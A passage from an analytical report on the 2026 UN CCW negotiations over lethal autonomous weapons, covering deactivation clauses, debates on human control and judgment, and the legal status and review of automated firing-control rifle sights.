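The first and third mostly repeat rules that apply to every weapon. The second also comes from existing law but has more bearing on autonomy. A commander would probably be allowed to use the road robot for an hour on a closed road, but probably not to let it roam a populated district for a week, even if it hit only army trucks. The prohibition does not require a stop control, because a commander can limit the effects in advance by choosing a short time and a small area.

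Under a fourth paragraph, states are not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but they may keep the minimum number they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

The text then turns to what it calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control". LAWS need this to comply with international law, and states "should" ensure it through measures that include:

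- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on significant changes to the mission parameters without human intervention, including changes through machine learning during the operation;
- deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

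A separate part of the text calls for training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. These could improve the chance of a successful intervention as much as the deactivation clause, since crews in past accidents usually failed to notice the error. But these are also steps that states "should" take. The text uses the firmer "must" for ensuring accountability, suppressing violations and investigating incidents. Those who design, develop or use LAWS also "must" take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account. A developer who considered the deactivation clause but decided that a data link would weigh too much would arguably have met that duty.

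### The deactivation clause

Under the group's December wording, states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a weapon satisfies the clause if it has a command that lets an operator shut it down, a timer or similar mechanism, or both.

The clause therefore has the same flaw as any rule that accepts either a stop or self-neutralisation. A munition with only a timer complies, even though nobody can call off a mistaken attack before the time runs out. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require both functions, but it would rule out an underwater vehicle that no radio signal can reach.

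The word "timely" is also unclear, because the clause does not specify what the deactivation must precede. A few days might be timely for a weapon left on a battlefield, while even ten seconds might be too long for a munition diving towards an ambulance. The clause also does not specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon, although the natural reading is a person, since it lists self-deactivation separately.

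By the final session, the measures had moved to paragraph 38 of the draft report the chair had circulated on 7 July, with deactivation in subparagraph D. Delegations debated it on 1 September, together with new wording from the chair. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that afternoon, records wide disagreement among them.

The United Arab Emirates supported timely deactivation or neutralisation as an operational guarantee for when a system departs from its task or from the law. Sri Lanka went further and argued that timely deactivation requires real-time control.

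The United States objected to "in a timely manner", arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It instead proposed requiring measures, to the extent feasible, to neutralise or deactivate a LAWS once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. It modelled this wording on the CCW's rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines. The proposal would cover weapons left over after a mission but not a mistaken attack during one. If a munition sent to find trucks dived at an ambulance, for example, the proposal would not require deactivation, because the army would still want the munition to find trucks.

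The American delegation proposed a second measure for that problem, which was to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, again to the extent feasible. This improves on the December clause in one respect, because it separates stopping an attack from disposing of a weapon, and a timer alone would do only the second. But the word "feasible", which the delegation explained by saying that intervening is sometimes not feasible, leaves the same loophole as the Kelly bill for weapons built without a data link.

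China proposed that developers incorporate appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". It pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. China's proposal is the only one of these that would expressly apply from the development stage, when engineers can still add a link or a receiver. But it would let developers decide which capabilities are appropriate and whether they are needed.

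On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that removed one paragraph and split a measure in two, which changed the numbering again. According to the United Nations transcript, he went through the main changes that morning without mentioning deactivation. On the last evening Türkiye referred to the measure on mission parameters as 36D. It had been 37D the day before, so the drafters had apparently deleted or merged another paragraph.

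| Version | Characterisation | Measures of control | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Part I, paragraph 1 | Part III, paragraph 7 | Part III, paragraph 7D |
| Draft report of 7 July 2026 and chair's suggestions debated on 1 September | 25 | 38 | 38D |
| Revised draft, 3 September | 25 | 37 | Probably 37E, if the order did not change |
| Text on the last evening, 4 September | 25 | 36 | Not confirmed |

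The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair suspended the meeting that evening and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late on the last permitted day. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegations' statements around the adoption show that a list of measures survived, but they don't give the report's wording on deactivation. They don't show whether that measure is still on the list, or whether it still contains "and/or" or "timely". Anyone citing the December clause as the agreed text would therefore need to check the report itself first.

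### Control over the weapon or over its effects

The deactivation clause was part of a larger argument about whether people must control the weapon or its effects. Controlling the weapon means that someone can direct or halt it while it operates, which usually requires a radio link and an attentive operator. People can often control the effects in advance by choosing the target type, place and time, and a timer, a fenced area and a short mission may be enough for this.

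The July draft kept the phrase "human judgment and control". Israel objected that joining the two words invites people to read the phrase as requiring continuing control over the system's operation. In its view, people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, operating parameters and mission plan, and through the decision to activate it. The chair's September suggestion reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment" and added that humans may exercise control directly or indirectly.

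The United Kingdom gave a substantive reason for supporting the new order. It argued that control includes more than human mechanisms. Armed forces also apply measures of control to the system itself and to the environment where they use it, and human judgment about the expected effects determines which measures the law requires. An electronic boundary that the robot cannot cross is one such measure. Pakistan answered that humans take all control measures, including setting the boundary and keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon. It feared that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself.

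Canada took a position similar to Britain's. It held that people decide what is necessary for the anticipated effects of an attack to be lawful, and that the control that follows may be direct or indirect, before or during the attack. In Canada's view, context determines how much of each is needed.

The ICRC also agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing rules under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, therefore shared a starting point with several states that are wary of one, but they disagreed about what controlling a weapon's effects requires in practice.

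The sharpest exchange was over Ireland's proposal to require that people retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore argued that this implied constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible to put into practice. An air-defence system, for example, faces threats that arrive within seconds, so a person is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. It suggested that a LAWS's onboard software might be able to abort later than a person could, though this would not help if the software had misidentified the target.

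Norway read the Irish wording more narrowly. In its view, if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the system then. The crew of an air-defence gun would have to be able to switch off the automatic mode when they learned that an airliner was about to pass, but would not have to approve or stop each shot. Norway's reading resolves most of Singapore's objection, but Finland would still have removed the words about the whole operation.

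The chair's wording allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the weapon's use will comply with the law. Norway and Pakistan feared that a judgment before activation would then always be enough. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan argued that a commander may have acted diligently at launch and still have no means of constraining the weapon afterwards. Israel had the opposite concern, that the phrase might require a human determination for each use, which in its view the law does not demand.

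Suppose a commander checks at 5:55 that a road is closed to civilians and activates the road robot for an hour. At 6:20 refugees break through a barrier and start driving towards it. If a determination before activation is enough, he met the requirement at 5:55. On Norway's reading, he has to reassess the attack when he hears about the refugees, and he needs some way to apply his new judgment to the robot, most obviously a stop control. The ICRC would also look at the limits he set beforehand, because a shorter mission or an area farther from the barrier could have protected the refugees without any message reaching the robot.

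The phrase was still "control and human judgment" on the last evening. Türkiye stated for the record that this phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. It also stated that the measure on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits a human has already authorised.

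A week later, in den Bosch told a preparatory committee that the agreed elements require control and human judgment and specify how people exercise it, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not mention whether the specification includes the ability to act after activation, which is the most important question for a stop control. Readers cannot tell the answer from the phrase "control and human judgment".

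### A minimum list or a menu

Even a well-worded deactivation measure has little force if a state may choose not to use it. The ICRC considered the measures in paragraph 38 of the September suggestions a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. It pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration and that some require only that users "can" do something. For example, an operator would have to be able to deactivate the robot but would not have to do so on every mission.

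Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Australia could not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. Israel considered the measures practical tools and wanted to introduce the list with "where appropriate". If these states are right, a state could omit the means of deactivation whenever other measures seemed sufficient.

The United States considered three measures always necessary for lawful attacks: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and taking steps to limit civilian harm. It did not include deactivation or intervention among them. It also considered the draft's rule that people "can" limit a weapon's effects too weak, because the law requires them to limit those effects as necessary.

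The chair's introductory wording avoided both "must" and "may". Norway thought this was a clever solution because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and Pakistan was willing to accept it if the group could not agree on an obligation. The wording may have been the only way to reach consensus, but it also lets two governments endorse the same list while one regards a stop as compulsory and the other regards it as an example.

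The December text had included a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously, which could have limited the damage without a radio link. This limit was already missing from these suggestions. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked the chair to restore it, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. If the robot may attack only three targets before it needs a new authorisation, a software fault can cause at most three wrongful attacks before a person looks again. A one-hour limit offers no such guarantee, because the robot could attack 20 trucks in that time. But a defensive gun with a limit on engagements might stop firing during a large attack, so the number would have to depend on the weapon's task.

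### What the group removed and what the ICRC wanted to add

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down". The organisation's statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had supported the earlier draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations. Austria similarly complained to the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

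The clearest known deletion is paragraph 34 of the July draft, on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and suggested that it could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The remaining prohibitions apply mainly to how armies use LAWS, and less to making them or selling them abroad. The deletion matters for deactivation because engineers decide whether a munition has a receiver for stop commands long before a commander uses it.

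In a working paper for the same session, the ICRC (2026) had asked states to preserve the characterisation and the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft. It also wanted any binding instrument to include two further rules, which the ICRC (2026) summarises in an accompanying article:

- a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly;
- a restriction of other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature".

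The ICRC has recommended the first rule since 2021. It argues on ethical grounds that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and on legal grounds that people protected from attack would be at risk. A soldier can gain that protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and a sensor image may not show it. Like ICRAC's similar proposal, the ban would matter most for weapons that cannot receive a stop command.

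The second rule depends on a distinction in humanitarian law, under which an object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature. A school becomes one by use if soldiers turn it into a barracks, and a hill may be one because of its location. The ICRC argued on 1 September that when a target is a military objective by nature, there is a much lower risk that it will be a protected civilian object when the weapon strikes it. A tank remains a military objective after the commander activates the weapon, but soldiers may leave the school an hour later, and the building will look the same to the weapon's camera.

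An earlier rolling text contained this restriction, but the December version referred only to "military objects". An army fighting a militia would have reason to oppose restoring the restriction. Militias often mount machine guns on civilian pickup trucks, which makes the trucks military objectives by use, and the ICRC's rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking them. But software could easily mistake a pickup with its gun removed, or with a metal pipe in the back, for an armed one. The army could still attack armed pickups with weapons whose targets a person selects.

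### American and Russian objections

The United States proposed detailed measures for LAWS, including the one on cancelling an engagement, but objected to making human control a standard in its own right. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States argued in 2025 that "human judgment and control" is a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. It added that states understand such terms differently and that combining them would leave more room for disagreement. It argued that the group should instead set out the existing legal requirements and the measures that help to carry them out. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes this as a consistent American position.

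The objection has some merit. Debate over the order of two nouns took up much of the last week, and Israel and Norway still interpret the phrase differently. A requirement that an operator be able to cancel an engagement is easier to test than a standard of "control". But a list of measures may omit something that a general standard would cover, and the American list would require the measure most relevant to an emergency stop only where feasible.

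Russia opposed any new rules. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He expected LAWS to have large advantages in complying with humanitarian law. Russia accepts human control as an important element of compliance but would let each state decide on its forms and methods. A state could then decide that a timer is enough, or that a weapon needs neither a timer nor a stop.

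Both countries nevertheless could join the consensus in September because the elements do not settle whether any future instrument will be binding, and both did. During the last week, France and Portugal reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty, and Türkiye went further and opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument. The agreement is therefore evidence that governments can accept common wording about autonomous weapons, but it only weakly suggests that they would accept that wording as law.

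### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva the following November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

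The outcome on 21 November was a compromise between the two. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The options include a binding protocol and a political declaration. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop".

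Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument remained possible. The UN secretary-general had asked states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

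Neither news report mentions a decision on deactivation, so the group will probably have to settle in the next two years whether a timer can replace a human stop and whether either is compulsory. Even a strong clause would bind only the states that joined a binding protocol, and under the consensus rule a single state could block its adoption. The 163 states could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as earlier coalitions did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That treaty could require a stop control despite American and Russian objections, but it would probably not cover those countries' weapons.

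## Automated sighting systems under humanitarian law

The elements that the Geneva group agreed on concern weapons that can choose targets without an operator. Armies are also buying automated sighting systems, which leave the choice of target to a soldier. These gunsights track the target by computer, calculate where to aim and, in some models, control the moment of firing. A soldier using one may hold the trigger without knowing exactly when the rifle will fire.

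### How a computerised sight works

A camera in the sight films the scene, and software searches the video for something that looks like a target, such as a small drone. Once the shooter locks on to it, the software follows it from frame to frame, estimates its speed and direction, and predicts where it will be when the bullet arrives.

Suppose a drone crosses the shooter's view at 15 metres per second, 150 metres away, and the bullet averages 850 metres per second. The bullet takes 150 ÷ 850 = 0.18 seconds to arrive, so the shooter has to aim about 2.6 metres ahead of an object that may be only 30 centimetres wide. The computer can calculate that distance far more reliably than a person can judge it by eye, but the calculation is correct only if the drone keeps to its course, and the shot will probably miss if the drone turns while the bullet is in flight.

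Holding the rifle steady is difficult too. At 150 metres, a 30-centimetre drone covers an angle of only about a tenth of a degree, and the barrel of a hand-held rifle easily wanders by more than that. After the shooter pulls the trigger, some sights delay the shot until the barrel lines up with the right point.

### Four kinds of sight

The legal differences between sights depend mostly on who selects the target and who decides when to fire. With an aiming aid, the software finds possible targets or shows where to aim, but the soldier makes both decisions.

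In February 2019 the US Army asked companies for technology for its ATLAS programme (Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System), which was meant to help combat vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could manually. After news reports linked the project to killer robots, the Army amended its notice to say that Directive 3000.09 still applied and that policy on autonomy had not changed. Army engineers told reporters that a soldier would still have to fire the gun. This was more reassuring than the amendment, because the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

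A firing-control sight lets the soldier select the target but controls when the gun fires. The best-known example is SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter. The sight automatically acquires a target in its field of view and draws a box around it, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers*. The shooter selects a target and locks on with a switch on the front of the rifle (Janes, 2023). When the shooter squeezes the trigger, the system releases the shot only when it calculates that the rifle is correctly aligned, according to Defence Blog's *Smart Shooter wins $5.8M U.S. Marines AI rifle scope deal*. The shooter can also turn this restriction off and fire at will, as the Russian-language news outlet RTVI reports in *Прицел с интеллектом* (2026).

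In June 2023, the British Army announced an initial order of 225 SMASH sights under a £4.6 million contract. Fiorenza's *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system* gives the number ordered as 500, with one for each platoon of 16 Air Assault Brigade. In the United States, the Pentagon's counter-drone office approved SMASH in June 2020, though Janes notes that this was not a contract. The US Army's most recent order, in May 2026, was worth $10.7 million.

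A much larger contract followed on 1 October. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force may order up to $150 million worth of SMASH technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* says the company signed contracts with the US Army, Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps within 12 months.

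Both governments present the sights mainly as a defence against drones, but the model in the May order, the SMASH 2000LE, also lets operators engage ground targets, according to Army Technology (2026). The law on attacking people therefore matters even if an army buys the sights to shoot at drones.

Smart Shooter's SMASH Hopper puts similar technology, with tracking, on a motorised gun mounted on a tripod or vehicle, which its operator controls from a safe distance. In September 2022 the newspaper Haaretz reported that the Israeli army had installed a remotely operated Smart Shooter system at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It could reportedly fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was testing the remote use of approved crowd-control methods and that the system would not fire live ammunition. If soldiers use such a gun to police a protest,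 the stricter rules on law enforcement apply, and people are not lawful targets merely because they are throwing stones.

A fully autonomous turret can select a target, aim and fire without a person. South Korean companies have developed sentry guns that can do this or come close. South Korea tried out one of them, the SGR-A1, near its border with North Korea in 2010, but accounts conflict over whether it could fire by itself. The maker of a later gun, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that its original version had an automatic firing mode. After customers asked for safeguards, the company required operators to enter a password and give permission before the gun could shoot.

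Some drones in Ukraine divide the work between operator and software much as a firing-control sight does, although the drone is itself the munition. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and software steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. Wood and colleagues cite the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, which advertises a "Last Mile module" that can keep to a target even if it moves. This is a marketing claim and does not show how often the module hits the right vehicle.

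### Which sights count as LAWS

The chair of the Geneva talks reads the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as depending on what a weapon can do, but excluding weapons that attack only a target or specific group of targets that people have determined. Applying both parts to the sights gives the following results.

| System | Who selects the target | Who times the shot | Is it a LAWS? |
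|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming aid | Soldier | Soldier | No |
| Firing-control sight | Soldier | Software, while the soldier holds the trigger | No |
| Remote mount with tracking | Operator | Operator, or software after the operator's command | Unclear if its software could do both |
| Turret able to engage alone | Software, in automatic mode | Software | Yes, even in manual mode |
| Lock-on drone | Pilot | Software steers to impact | No, if it can attack only the marked target |

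SMASH falls outside the category of autonomous weapons because the shooter selects the target and, according to published descriptions, the software can hold back a shot but cannot fire unless someone squeezes the trigger. Even if an update made the sight choose targets by itself, the shooter could still refuse to fire by not squeezing the trigger.

A motorised mount is harder to classify because its trigger is electronic. If the gun can already detect people, follow them and turn towards them, only a few lines of software may prevent it from firing without the operator. The chair's interpretation does not settle whether such a gun "is capable of" attacking alone before anyone changes that software. A turret with a password-protected automatic mode is easier to classify because it already has the capability, and the password only controls access to it. Loading the gun with sponge-tipped bullets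 would not exempt it, because the characterisation also covers weapons that only injure.

Whether a lock-on drone is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) depends on what its software does when the drone loses sight of the target. If a truck drives behind a building and the drone can only continue to the last known position or crash, the pilot has determined the target. If the drone can search for another truck, it is a LAWS. Wood and colleagues write that last-mile systems often will not be properly autonomous but will "retain that capability", which is enough to make them LAWS under the chair's reading.

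Several delegations thought the exclusion was too broad. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, Ireland was concerned that it creates a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Brazil's change would probably make little difference to a drone that covers its last 500 metres in 20 seconds, or to a rifle sight that fires within a few seconds, but it could end the exclusion for a missile that flies for an hour towards a group of vehicles.

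Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each member of the group. Suppose the operator of a remote mount marks five fighters standing together and a sixth man joins them. Under Bangladesh's wording, the weapon would not be exempt if it could attack the sixth man, because no person had chosen him. The chair kept "specific group of targets", which makes it less clear whether someone who joins later counts as part of the group.

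The same division of labour affects the duty to verify targets. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) breaks this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and singling out the actual person or object. A shooter using a firing-control sight can do all four before squeezing the trigger, whereas the operator of a turret in automatic mode specifies only a category, such as armed men crossing a fence, and software singles out the individual later.

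Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object and lasts until somebody or something has identified that target, so the turret's operator cannot fulfill the duty at activation. By Sari's account, the ICRC expects the operator to fulfill it before launch and holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If both are right about the law, an operator could not lawfully use the turret against targets nobody has yet seen. An army that wants to do so has to show either that its limits on place and target type are tight enough to verify the targets in advance or that the law allows software to do part of the verification.

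### When a civilian steps into the line

Suppose a soldier with a fire-control sight sees a man aiming a rifle at her patrol from 200 metres away. She locks on to him and squeezes the trigger. Her barrel wavers, so the sight delays the shot. Before the rifle fires, a woman walks out of a doorway towards the line of fire.

The soldier only has to let go of the trigger to suspend the attack. By engineering standards for emergency stops, this is a very good control. It takes one action, needs no radio link, and the gun does not fire if she does nothing further. She also has no legal excuse for keeping hold of the trigger, since suspending the attack is plainly a practical possibility.

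It is less certain that she can stop the shot in time. Assume, for illustration, that she takes 0.8 seconds to notice the woman and decide to stop, and another 0.1 seconds to release the trigger. A bullet averaging 800 metres per second then takes 0.25 seconds to cover the 200 metres. If the woman is walking at 1.4 metres per second and would reach the line of fire at the same time as the bullet, she must appear at least 1.4 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.25) = 1.6 metres away from the line for her appearance to prevent the shot. If she runs at 4 metres per second, the distance is 4.6 metres.

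An ordinary rifle has much the same limit, because its user also needs time to notice someone and stop pulling the trigger. But she fires almost immediately after her last look, whereas a soldier using the sight may hold the trigger for several seconds after deciding to fire, and is likely to spend that time steadying the box on the fighter. This wait can make the shot more dangerous to passers-by if she treats the decision as finished, but it need not if she keeps watching the street.

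The tracking software can also lose its target or switch to the wrong person when one person crosses in front of another. If it loses the target and blocks the shot, the woman is safe. If the box moves to her, the sight may release the shot as soon as the rifle points at her, even though the soldier verified and chose the man. The public descriptions of SMASH do not explain what happens in this situation or mention any check for people in the line of fire.

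Technicians who work close to industrial robots hold an enabling switch that must stay in its middle position for the robot to move. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because frightened people sometimes clench their hands. A rifle trigger has no such protection, so a soldier who tenses up at the sight of the woman will keep the trigger pulled.

Releasing the trigger is therefore an adequate stop for an attentive shooter with a clear view, but a weak one in a crowded street. Designers could improve it by cancelling the shot if the rifle has not fired within, say, one second, and by requiring the shooter to lock on again whenever anything passes in front of the target. Both changes would reduce the number of hits. That may not be worthwhile against a drone in open sky, but it is reasonable when the target is a person and others are nearby.

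A lock-on drone gives its pilot less control than a weapon with a trigger the operator can release. Once jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot stop the attack, and the safety of a civilian who gets into the marked truck during the last 20 seconds depends entirely on what the software can recognise.

### Whether a sight needs a legal review

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them, so the United Kingdom cannot rely on a review by Smart Shooter or by Israel.

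More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, though the United States has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Some lawyers argue that every state must conduct reviews anyway, because states are barred from using unlawful weapons and so must find out which weapons are unlawful. Not all governments accept this argument.

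According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated on the last evening of the Geneva talks that the legal reviews in paragraph 37 of the final text are for each state to conduct according to its own obligations, and that it did not accept the paragraph as evidence of customary law. Türkiye also listed paragraph 37 among those that use "must". Under the December 2025 rolling text, states "should" conduct reviews in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had objected in March to the opening phrase that made reviews additional to those obligations, pointing out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation.

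An army could reasonably argue that a simple telescopic sight is an accessory and not a weapon, because it injures no one by itself. The argument is much weaker for a sight that controls when the rifle fires, because such a sight changes how the rifle works and how it can fail. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons supports reviewing the rifle and sight together, since it covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. The guide is influential but not binding.

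Software updates raise the same issue more often. In its December text, the GGE on LAWS asked for a review of any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. An update that makes the box easier to see in sunlight would not need a review, but one that enables a counter-drone sight to recognise people, or to lock on without waiting for the shooter, probably would.

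But that clause covers only LAWS. A rifle sight falls outside it, so an army could expand the sight's functions one update at a time without the clause ever applying. Article 36 is not limited to LAWS, but it does not define "new", and each state reviews its own weapons. States could close the gap by agreeing that an update requires a fresh review if it changes who selects the target, who times the shot or what the software can recognise.

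A useful review would need information beyond the manufacturer's description, such as how often the tracker jumps to the wrong person and how it performs in smoke, at dusk and in a crowd. Lawyers could then approve the sight for shooting at drones but restrict its use against people in towns. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews, and few do. Neither the British nor the American government seems to have published one for SMASH.

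### Lasers in sights

Many sights use a laser to measure distance, and a strong enough laser can damage eyes. CCW Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. More than 100 states have accepted the protocol, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel.

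Under Article 3, the ban does not cover blindness as an incidental or collateral effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. A rangefinder that accidentally injures someone's eyes is therefore not an illegal weapon. Article 2 still requires its users to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid permanently blinding people. The protocol also gives less protection to someone looking through binoculars, because binoculars magnify the light and the person's vision is no longer unenhanced.

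Automation affects the precautions more than the ban. RTVI reports that one SMASH model, the X4, has an additional built-in rangefinder that works either when the shooter chooses or automatically as part of the system's calculations. When it works automatically, the shooter does not decide on each pulse and cannot first check whether somebody is looking at her, so training her to use the laser sparingly would achieve little. The better precaution is to use a wavelength and power that do not injure the eye at the distances where people are likely to be.

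Protocol IV's prohibition depends on what designers intended, so a powerful rangefinder that could blind people remains lawful if its makers built it to measure distance. A test based on capability, like the one in the Geneva characterisation, would not allow that defence.

### Accuracy, civilians and the move to autonomy

The main humanitarian argument for these sights is that they block badly aimed shots, which reduces the number of stray bullets that could hit someone else. Soldiers who trust the sight may also not need to fire long bursts or call for heavier weapons. The argument is strongest for shooting at drones, because every bullet that misses lands somewhere the shooter cannot see.

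When soldiers fire at people, greater accuracy helps only if they have chosen the right target. Suppose they fire 100 shots, 5 of them at civilians they have mistaken for fighters. Suppose also that an ordinary rifle hits its target 30% of the time, the sight raises this to 80%, and 2% of misses hit a bystander.

| | Ordinary rifle | With the sight |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken targets hit | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
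| Bystanders hit by misses | 70 × 0.02 = 1.4 | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 |
| Total | 2.9 | 4.4 |

With these invented figures, the sight harms more civilians. In general, it reduces the total only if a miss is more likely to hit a bystander than a shot is to be aimed at the wrong person. But the calculation assumes that soldiers fire once and stop. If they keep firing until they hit, they hit a person targeted by mistake with or without the sight, and the sight only reduces the average number of misses per hit from 2.3 to 0.25. The sight then spares civilians, except those who would have used the first miss to run or show that they were unarmed.

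Published evidence does not show which of these is closer to the truth. The British Army promises "a high probability of hit" against small drones and says one of its battalions tested SMASH in 2022, but its announcement gives no results. To answer the question, testers would have to report how often the sight locked on to the wrong object and how often shooters let go in time, as well as hit rates.

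Makers' figures about training data cannot replace such tests. Wood and colleagues examine the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose software was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that these would make a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The running time is a rough guide at best, since software learns far more from 800,000 pictures of different places and weather than from nine hours of footage of one road. The proportion of targets the missile misidentifies would be more informative than either number.

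Critics of automated sights also worry that they make full autonomy easier. An army that has software to detect and track targets and time the shot already has most of the technology for an autonomous gun. A motorised mount can point the weapon, leaving the soldier only to select the target and give the order to fire. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter notes that the newest SMASH sights can also connect to external sensors and battle management systems. In time, a headquarters could send targets to the shooter, who might accept them as readily as officers reportedly accepted names from a list.

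This concern is justified, but the technology does not make autonomy inevitable. Customers of the Super aEgis II asked for safeguards that gave the final decision back to an operator. Banning firing-control sights would not prevent autonomy, since turrets can use cameras and software from many other sources, and it would deprive soldiers under drone attack of a useful defence.

It would make sense to regulate the point at which a gun no longer needs a person to fire it. A hand-held rifle's mechanism requires someone to pull the trigger, and an inspector can check this. On a motorised mount, the requirement for a person may exist only in software, and an update can remove it. A rule could require such mounts to have a separate firing circuit that closes only while an operator holds a switch, so that changing the software alone would not let the gun fire by itself.
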